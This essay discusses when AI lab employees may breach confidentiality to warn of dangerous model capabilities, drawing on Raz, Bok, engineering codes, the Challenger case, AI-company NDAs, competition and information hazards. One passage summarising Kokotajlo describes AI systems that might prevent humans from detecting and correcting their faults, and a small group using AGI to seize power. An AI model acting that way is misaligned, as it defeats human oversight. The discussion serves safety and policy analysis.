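In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how a promise differs from an ordinary reason. He imagines a man named Colin who has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. Sending the son to a private school might prevent Colin from leaving his job to write a book. That is a real reason against the school, and perhaps a strong one, but Colin has promised not to act on it, so he leaves it out of his decision instead of weighing it against the other reasons.

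An exclusionary reason, in Raz's sense, is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz understands some obligations as "protected reasons", which combine a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that rules out some of the considerations against doing it (Heuer 2023, *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*).

On this account, the evaluator's agreement gives her a reason to keep quiet and also excludes some of her reasons for talking. She can't justify a leak on the grounds that a friend at another company would be fascinated, or that science generally goes better in the open. Even if she is right about science, part of what she promised was not to reopen that question each time she learned something interesting.

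A promise doesn't exclude every reason for breaking it, though. Raz holds that a promise gives a person reason to disregard "at least some" of the reasons against keeping it, according to the abstract of *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*, a critical response to him. Heuer gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. Agreeing to lunch doesn't mean agreeing to ignore the relative's need.

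A company that wants complete silence has to claim that the evaluator agreed to set aside danger to strangers as a reason to speak. It is hard to see how she could have agreed to that. She can give up her own interests, but the people a pathogen might infect never signed the agreement, got nothing in return and don't know it exists. A contract can settle what she and the company owe each other, but it can't reduce what either of them owes to other people. If Claudius had paid a builder to keep quiet about the priests' order, the man who bought the house would have been treated just as badly.

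One might object that lawyers routinely keep secrets at the expense of strangers, but their professional rules make an exception for danger. A lawyer whose client confesses to an old crime stays silent even though the victim's family would desperately like to know, but the family's safety doesn't depend on knowing. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. This supports an exception for dangerous capabilities too, although a narrower one than the evaluator might want, because the rule permits lawyers to speak without requiring it, and a 5% chance of disaster is far from reasonably certain.

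Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons never play any role in deliberation. The obvious alternative is to give the promise a heavy weight and compare it with all the other reasons. This makes little difference for the pathogen result, because even on Raz's account the promise does not exclude the lives at stake, which could easily outweigh it. The two approaches differ more in small cases, such as a model that is slightly better at chemistry than its rivals. Someone who weighs each case afresh will keep the promise only until she finds a marginally better reason to break it, whereas on Raz's account she should stop looking for one. A critic can answer that she should also weigh the value of being predictable, in which case the practical difference is probably small.

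A promise of confidentiality doesn't cancel an employee's duty to warn people of serious danger, but it should affect how she carries it out. The company can fairly complain if she reveals more than the recipient needs, or tells a newspaper what she could have told an official.

### Loyalty and accusation

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok identifies three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, a breach of loyalty, and an accusation. She compares the whistleblower to a player who blows the whistle on his own team although he is neither the referee nor the coach. Bok derives a duty from each element. Because whistleblowers are dissenting, they should check that their facts are right and that the public has an interest in them. Because they are breaching loyalty, they should try the channels inside the organisation first, if there is time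 and the channels work. Because they are accusing particular people, they should treat those people fairly, which for Bok counts against anonymous accusations.

An evaluator can report a capability without accusing anyone. The sentence "The new model can help a novice grow this pathogen" describes a model, and the managers may have done nothing wrong. It becomes an accusation only if she adds that they know this and plan to release the model anyway. This makes her first report easier to justify than most whistleblowing, and suggests that she should make it early, before anyone is to blame.

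In *Secrets* (1982), Bok bases confidentiality on people's control over information about themselves, respect for the relationships in which they share it, the pledge of silence, and the benefit to society when people can safely seek help. The first two strongly support keeping a patient's secrets, but they apply less to a company, which has no private life. The case for keeping a company's secrets therefore has to rest mainly on the pledge and on whatever good the secrecy does.

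### Recipes, weaknesses and embarrassments

How much good a promise of confidentiality does depends on the secret. Some secrets, such as the mixture of data that made a model good at biology, have commercial value. An evaluator should keep these secrets unless the people she warns need them in order to act, which will be rare.

Some secrets protect people, such as a working way around the model's safeguards or a gap in the company's defences against hackers. An employee should keep these from the public even if she never promised to, so a promise of confidentiality doesn't conflict with the safety of strangers here. She should tell only those who can fix the problem or defend against it.

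A company also keeps secrets to avoid embarrassment or scrutiny. It might hide that it skipped a test it had publicly committed to run, or that managers saw a test result and told staff not to write it down. A promise to keep such a secret has very little weight when safety is at stake. The company benefits from the silence because outsiders lose the chance to object, which is close to what Cicero meant by concealment.

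One document can contain all three, and companies have an incentive to describe the embarrassing parts as commercial. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal criticises courts for denying defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. She proposes protecting whistleblowers to counter this kind of secrecy. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked being sued under his non-disclosure agreements when he revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. The people in those profiles had a claim to know about the technique that was much stronger than the company's commercial interest in hiding it.

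Anthropic's reasons for removing METR's evidence were similarly mixed, since McCandlish cited both commercial damage and the risk of giving others a roadmap. Readers of the published report can't tell how much material was removed for each reason.

An insider can often answer this question by asking how a report would harm the company if the recipient kept it secret. Telling a discreet official about a training method or a weakness in the safeguards would do the company almost no harm, but revealing that managers ignored a dangerous result may harm it a good deal, because the official might act on it. So a company that objects even to a confidential report may well be protecting itself from scrutiny. The test is imperfect because officials leak and hackers break into government computers. Those risks are a good reason to leave the method out of the report, but they hardly justify withholding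 the fact that the capability exists.

### What the professional codes require

Engineers have faced this conflict for much longer than AI researchers. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If somebody overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also requires them to keep their clients' and employers' information confidential. But its main confidentiality clause makes an exception for anything the law or the code itself authorises or requires them to reveal, so safety takes priority when the two duties conflict.

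The society's Board of Ethical Review applied this ranking in 1989 to a case that resembles Cicero's unhealthy house. An owner who was selling an occupied apartment building hired an engineer to examine its structure, and they agreed to keep the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner mentioned that the electrical and mechanical systems broke the safety codes and that he didn't plan to fix them. The engineer told him that the residents could get hurt and noted the conversation briefly in the confidential report, but told nobody else. The board decided that the engineer had acted unethically by not informing the public authorities, even though he had promised confidentiality, the defects lay outside his speciality, and he had learned of them from his own client.

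The ACM, the main American society for computing professionals, is more cautious. Under its 2018 code, members should protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. Even then, they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. A dangerous capability isn't in itself evidence of any of these violations. However, the code also obliges members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and requires extraordinary care over risks in machine learning systems. It accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act, but warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Together, these clauses suggest that the evaluator should go to her managers first. If they ignore a serious risk, their failure to act may itself violate the code, in which case she could disclose evidence of it to appropriate authorities.

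The IEEE, a society of electrical and electronics engineers, has the simplest rule. Its members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The code has no clause about an employer's secrets. It also doesn't specify whom to tell, so it gives little help in choosing between an official and a journalist.

### Boisjoly's memo

On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly sent a memo headed "Company Private" to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering at Morton Thiokol. It was about the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had been getting past the seals on some flights, and Boisjoly warned that the company could lose a flight and everyone on board if it didn't give the problem priority.

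On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA because very cold weather was forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning. Cold rubber seals more slowly, so they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest flight until then. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off.

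The NSPE clause requires engineers whose managers have overruled them on a matter of life and death to tell the client and any other appropriate authority. Some managers at NASA, the client, had heard the engineers' case, but the presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know the engineers had opposed the launch. It seems somebody should have told those officials, and probably the astronauts too.

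Boisjoly could have given the warning without revealing trade secrets. He could have left out the drawings of the joint and the records of earlier damage, and said only that the engineers who worked on the boosters advised against launching in such cold. But he had about twelve hours, most of them at night, and no obvious way to reach the right people. He told the commission that he had had his say and wouldn't take away management's right to decide. So he seems to have stayed within the usual channels out of respect for the chain of command rather than because of a promise to keep secrets.

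Confidentiality mattered more after the accident, when Boisjoly gave the commission his memos. By then the heading "Company Private" protected hardly anything a rival could use and mostly protected Thiokol from blame. The commission needed the memos to find out why seven people had died and to stop it from happening again. All three codes would support his disclosure.

### Researchers without a licence

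Many evaluators of AI models come from mathematics or physics and have never joined the ACM or the IEEE. Even a member who ignores the ACM's code risks only expulsion. A licence would give the code more force. It could also help an evaluator whose managers told her to keep quiet, because she could answer that silence might end her career.

Licensing wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. A professional code also does little to protect someone who obeys it. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that such a code can sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal, but it rejected the claim of the doctor who brought the case.

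The codes may be most useful as evidence of what the promise meant. A company that hires engineers and computer scientists can easily find out that their professional bodies put public safety above an employer's secrets, so it can hardly claim that it reasonably expected complete silence about a danger.

### Agreements that paid for silence

A non-disclosure agreement forbids staff to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if everything they say is true and already public. The second agreement doesn't help keep dangerous instructions or weaknesses in the safeguards secret, so almost all the protection it adds is against embarrassment and scrutiny.

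Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Vox made the terms public in May 2024, and the company backed down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the provision had "genuinely embarrassed" him (Engadget, *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*) and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then reported that he and other executives had signed paperwork implying that they knew about it (Futurism, *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*).

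The moral case for keeping a promise is much weaker for OpenAI's departing employees than for the evaluator, who got a job in exchange for hers. OpenAI offered them what they already owned, and a promise made under that kind of pressure is not freely made in any ordinary sense.

OpenAI said it would release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Jacob Hilton, one of those former employees, credited the company for this, but said in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff may still fear being "fired and sued for damages" if they disclose something. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

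In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They wanted an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that staff should use such a route first once it exists, but wanted to keep their freedom to go public until then. This is quite close to Bok's position, and it gives companies an incentive to build a channel that works.

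### Reports that a contract cannot forbid

American law already limits these contracts. SEC rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had told witnesses in internal investigations that they might lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC treated the wording alone as a breach, although it knew of nobody the warning had silenced.

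The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up any SEC reward. Whistleblowers alleged something similar about OpenAI in a 2024 complaint to the SEC. According to a later letter described in Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*, OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC had responded to the complaint, but Engadget had no details of any action.

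The rule helps the evaluator only if the danger also matters to investors. She might have something to report to the SEC if OpenAI told investors that a model couldn't assist with pathogens while her results showed that it could. That is much less clear if OpenAI told them nothing about pathogens.

A 2016 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), covers trade secrets more generally. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer fails to notify an employee, it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

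The immunity applies only if the evaluator suspects a violation of law. Building a model with a dangerous capability is not in itself illegal, although newer laws such as California's SB 53 create duties that a company might breach. The immunity also doesn't protect her for breaking into files she had no right to open. Because the text covers only trade-secret law, the company might still sue her for breach of contract, though courts are often unwilling to enforce contracts that stop people from reporting crimes.

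### Journalists and outside researchers

Neither the SEC rule nor the trade-secret immunity protects an employee who gives the information to a journalist or to a researcher at another organisation. The companies' own policies now matter a good deal for these disclosures, and OpenAI has published the most detailed one. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, calls it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

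The policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, lets staff report concerns to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The authorities include regulators, the police, Congress and the California Attorney General. The policy gives "emerging risk from new model capabilities" as an example of a safety concern, so the evaluator's result clearly qualifies. But it also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. When OpenAI (2026) published the policy, it added that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason.

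OpenAI's internal procedure is weaker for safety concerns than for misconduct. The company's compliance team investigates misconduct and aims to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is not a formal investigation under the policy. If informed managers have decided to release the model, the evaluator may learn only that the right people made the decision.

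The policy treats staff differently depending on where they work. In the European Union, an employee who reports a possible breach of EU law may be protected if she goes to the press after earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. She may also be protected if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. A colleague in San Francisco with the same result has no such provision.

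Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected failures to comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. It leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. The published policy would therefore not cover a dangerous capability that the company handled as its commitments require, even if an evaluator thought those commitments too weak.

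In October 2026, some British staff at Google DeepMind discovered that their contracts forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told them that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires but didn't change existing contracts. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but this helps only if the worker knows about it and is confident enough that her disclosure qualifies to risk a lawsuit. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* concluded that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

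Outside researchers are in some ways the most awkward case. An evaluator at OpenAI who doubts her own result might learn most from a biologist at a university or a tester at METR, who could tell her whether it is alarming. The 2024 letter asked for a route to this kind of independent expert, but OpenAI's list of outside authorities contains only public bodies, so she needs the company's permission to show such a person confidential results. She is therefore freer to take her result to a congressional committee, which may have nobody who can interpret it, than to an expert who could. Even where staff work with outsiders as part of their job, it can be unclear what they may share, as in the dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

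## Does competition between companies weaken the duty?

Suppose the evaluator's managers agree that people would be safer knowing about the pathogen result, but still refuse to announce it because a rival is only a few months behind. They are now claiming that telling the truth during a race does more harm than good, and are no longer relying on her promise of confidentiality.

### The case for saying nothing

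Rivals learn from an announcement what is possible. Most research ideas fail, so a company that hears of another's success can put more money into the same problem with less fear of wasting it. It might then develop the same capability months earlier than it otherwise would, with worse safeguards.

A candid company may also fall behind a less careful one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes the view that when one developer tries to act responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. If officials delay the evaluator's model after her report and customers move to the rival, the best model on the market might come from the company that tested least.

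The evaluator could make a similar argument about herself. If the company fires her for speaking up, it will hire someone else, perhaps someone who worries less. The company will still release the model, and it will have lost the person most likely to object to the next one.

The worry about careless rivals is the most serious of these, but every company can raise it about the others. They can't all be more careful than the rest, and managers are badly placed to judge whether their own company is.

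### Who learns the secret anyway?

Competition also makes outsiders need the information more. A company with no rivals could wait while health officials prepared, but one in a close race has reasons to test less, release sooner and describe its results favourably, so outsiders can rely less on its judgement.

Secrecy may also fail to stop rivals or foreign states from learning what is kept from the public. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In June 1943 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating military spending, to stop asking about one of its plants. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union for more than a year. Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, after he became president. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts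 that secrecy is sometimes necessary to prevent leaks, but thinks keeping a project secret from the legislature should always require an extremely strong justification.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo sees a good chance that somebody will train AGI before the end of the decade. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the company that trains it to use it to build stronger systems while keeping it secret for months, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.

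With AI doing much of the research, only a few dozen people would work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks such a group would most likely trust a system that it shouldn't. He worries most about faults that lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, because even one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers. If the group got everything right, its members would control a system that could help them take over the government. They would also face smaller temptations, such as using it to avoid trial for reckless decisions.

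Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by setting off a race that someone careless would win. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public doesn't.

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and reporting rules that would make the promise hard to break. Once a model reached a set score, the company would publish its best internal results on all the important capabilities. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models it uses internally. The company would also publish its reasons for thinking the public is safe, and its staff could criticise those reasons openly without asking permission. Terrorists would still have no access to the model itself. Kokotajlo estimates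 that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the company's safety claims. He also argues that a small group would find it harder to seize power if everyone else knew what was happening. He is not confident in this argument, and even less confident in the particular measures.

One commenter on the essay replied that the measures would greatly speed up other developers by pointing them towards the right research and helping them secure very large investments. Rivals could also distil any model that outsiders can use, by training their own models on its outputs. The commenter didn't expect American companies to spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might learn a lot from disclosure that they wouldn't otherwise. Disclosure might also help the wrong companies, because a developer that spends heavily on guarding its secrets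 may also spend heavily on safety, and that developer would lose the most under a transparency rule.

Another commenter answered that these are good reasons for a company not to publish alone, but that a policy should be judged by what happens when everyone has to follow it. On this view, the effect of a disclosure policy depends on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. If they don't, a closer race does little damage, and disclosure brings in people from outside the industry. This commenter also thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because they have no credible source. The first commenter had some sympathy with this, and thought that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

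### How much does a bare report help a rival?

Part of this disagreement comes from treating Kokotajlo's measures as a single proposal. Access to a model allows distillation, and staff who talk freely about their work may give away methods, but a published test score does neither. The factual question for a duty to disclose is how much sooner a rival would get a capability if it learned that the capability exists and how strong it is, but nothing about the method.

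Nobody seems to have measured how much knowing that a capability exists helps rivals reproduce it, but the release of OpenAI's o1 suggests that it may help. No rival released a comparable reasoning model during the ten months in which OpenAI kept o1 secret. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 without publishing the full method, and about ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. However, this case doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that o1 existed, because rivals could also use the model, OpenAI had said that it relied on reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea.

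However, another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought that progress was predictable enough for rivals to guess where a leading company was ahead, such as in better memory or the ability to work on longer tasks. If so, rivals would learn little from a bare report that a capability exists.

Whether competition weakens the duty probably depends on the capability. If rivals learn that a model doubles the speed of AI research, they all have a reason to copy it and an argument to put to investors. They have almost no commercial reason to copy a model because it can help a novice grow a pathogen. The objection to Kokotajlo is therefore strongest for the systems that worry him most, and weak for the evaluator's result.

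It also matters how much time a report would save a rival. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A report that saved a rival six weeks would therefore be a serious loss to a careful company in the lead, while one that saved a few days would hardly matter. A confidential report to officials should save the rival no time unless somebody leaks it.

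### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B have each found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to disclose it. If both conceal it, each gets a payoff of 1. If both disclose, each gets 3, because governments can prepare and neither company loses ground. If only one discloses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. The table shows A's payoffs, and B faces the same ones.

| Company A's choice | If B conceals | If B discloses |
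|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 0 | 3 |
| Conceal | 1 | 4 |
| Conceal, with a penalty of 2 | −1 | 2 |

Without a penalty, A does better by concealing, whether or not B discloses. The same is true for B, so both conceal and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for concealment makes disclosure the better choice whatever the other company does, so both disclose and get 3 instead of 1, without incurring the penalty.

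A penalty deters concealment only if it is large enough given the chance of getting caught. Concealment is worth 1 more than disclosure in either column, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough only if a company that conceals has more than a 50% chance of getting caught. If regulators catch one case in ten, the penalty must be more than 10.

These numbers measure only the companies' gains. Losing money is a poor excuse by itself, since the seller of the unhealthy house in Cicero's example would also have lost money by telling the truth. When rivals stay silent, competition excuses a company from disclosing only if disclosure would also leave the public worse off, for example by putting a more careless company in the lead.

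A company under competitive pressure can still support a common rule. It can ask for a law that also binds its rivals, promise to publish when they do, and in the meantime confidentially tell officials what it knows. If it publicly blames competition while lobbying against such a law, it loses that excuse, because it is helping to maintain the situation it complains about.

Critics raised two objections to common rules in 2026. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb costs that small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to regulate. Both objections are good reasons for someone other than the companies to write the rules. But Karpf's applies less to a disclosure rule than to a speed limit, which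 might protect the leader's position. The leader would probably bear the heaviest burden under a disclosure rule because it has the most to reveal.

### Calls for a common rule in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to make competition a reason not to pause development. It had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that month that it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing is different from disclosing a dangerous capability, but either can put a company behind its competitors if it acts alone.

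In July, staff from several companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The version that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Sam Altman, so the signatories weren't rebelling against their managers.

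In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic could open itself to outside evaluation alone. It would immediately commit to letting evaluators such as METR work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check its practices and report incidents. He said limits on the rate of progress would need cooperation from the other companies and some help from government, and a global agreement would also need other governments.

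Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is some evidence that a company can open up first and have a rival follow, although the access is for evaluators, not the public. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have since given evaluators less access than employees have, because the companies still have intellectual property to hide.

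Outlook India also reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, thought research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from release. Insiders would then know about those capabilities for longer before the public did, which would make disclosure more important.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. They say antitrust law forbids rivals from making such an agreement, though they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had already asked for an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

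Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for failing to share warnings. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and sharing information about threats lawful. Two former competition officials, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, agree that companies need no exemption to work together on safety. Some proposals combine warnings with pauses. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers are told so that they can pause work on similar models. Telling rivals what is possible then helps contain the danger, if they do pause. But the legal risk grows as the commitment to pause becomes more binding.

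*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on 30 November. The column, reposted by Ya Libnan, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

The existing arrangements were voluntary. Six companies had signed an accord at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its milestones, including external auditors by the end of the year and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the listed milestones requires a company to tell the public what its models can do. The government may learn more through a separate programme, under which it asks companies for access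 to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

Amodei also argues that competition can reward responsible behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the two-company example, disclosure would be the better choice even without a penalty if it brought in recruits and customers worth more than 1. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but worries that candidates may name a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters.

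Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a company can act alone despite competition, and OpenAI also delayed some of its own work. If these companies can give up weeks of development, they can probably tell health officials about a dangerous capability, which should hurt their competitive position much less.

### Does the excuse pass to employees?

Competition between companies partly weakens the duty. If publishing a result would help a careless rival, it would do so whoever published it, so the evaluator has the same reason as her managers to keep it out of the newspapers. The company's lost sales matter less to her decision, though her promise to the company gives her some reason to consider them. Neither the help to a rival nor the lost sales is a strong reason against a confidential report to officials.

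The argument that the company will replace an employee who leaves is a stronger objection to resigning than to disclosing. If she resigns without telling anyone, her successor can do the same work and outsiders have learned nothing. But officials she warned before leaving can still act on what she told them.

If she is dismissed for speaking, officials could still lose future warnings. Suppose she would otherwise stay for four more years and report one dangerous result a year, while her replacement would report only half of them. If she speaks now, officials gain one warning and lose two later ones. But she will face the same choice next year, and if she stays silent each time to keep her job, she will never give any of the later warnings. The argument can justify saving her credibility for a more serious result only if she has some idea of what would be serious enough.

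Whether a common rule would work also depends on employees. The penalty in the two-company example works only if companies that conceal are caught, and often only their staff know there is anything to find. If insiders' reports raised the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, a penalty of 2 would be enough, instead of one above 10. A rule against concealment therefore depends more on employees who are willing to report when companies gain more by concealing.

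Until such a rule exists, staff can ask for one together, as the signatories did in July. Even this poses some legal risk for their employers, since the antitrust complaint cites a July staff statement as an early sign of coordination. A general statement about competition also contains no test results, so an evaluator could have signed it without telling anyone outside the company about the pathogen result.

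## When would disclosure itself do harm?

The evaluator's pathogen result might help someone make a weapon, depending on how much of it she reveals and who hears it, while a general statement about competition would not. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of risk an information hazard, meaning a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

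### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom lists more than thirty kinds of information hazard, of which three matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has to search countless ways of doing harm for an effective one, and experts who publicly worry about one of them shorten that search.

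The prompts that get dangerous instructions out of the evaluator's model are a data hazard. The fact that the model can help a novice grow a pathogen is an idea hazard. A newspaper article about that fact would be an attention hazard, even if the company had already mentioned it deep in a technical document.

The harm from revealing only that a dangerous capability exists depends on who can use the model. While only employees have access, an outside attacker who hears about the capability can do little with it. Once the model is on sale, an attacker who hears about the capability knows which model to buy access to. Revealing that a capability exists is therefore usually safer before release, which is also when outsiders know least about it.

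Hiding something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and he thinks the best response is often to do nothing. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. A manager who wants to hide a test result because it is an information hazard therefore needs to explain who would use the information and how it would help them, since the label alone is not a reason.

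### A sentence to a regulator and a page of prompts

| What the evaluator reveals | What a biosecurity official could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Ask for the results and look into delaying the release | Try the model, if he can get access |
| How strong it is | Decide how urgent the problem is | Judge whether the model is worth his time |
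| The prompts that elicit it | Repeat the test and check the safeguards | Skip much of the work of getting dangerous answers |

Most officials don't need the prompts, which are what an attacker would most want. If a small technical team needs the prompts to repeat the test, the company could let them work on the company's computers.

If the evaluator tells one regulator in confidence that the capability exists, an attacker learns nothing unless the regulator leaks it, and then he learns only that it exists. If she publishes the prompts, everyone with access to the model can try them, and she can't withdraw them. The company can block those prompts, but similar ones might work on other companies' models.

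A vague public warning can also do harm. Bostrom points out that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the remedy may then be to provide more. If the evaluator announces only that a new model is alarmingly good at biology, attackers learn where to look, but a hospital planner learns too little to prepare. The evaluator would do better to give officials a full account first and let them decide what advice to publish with the warning.

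### The unilateralist's curse

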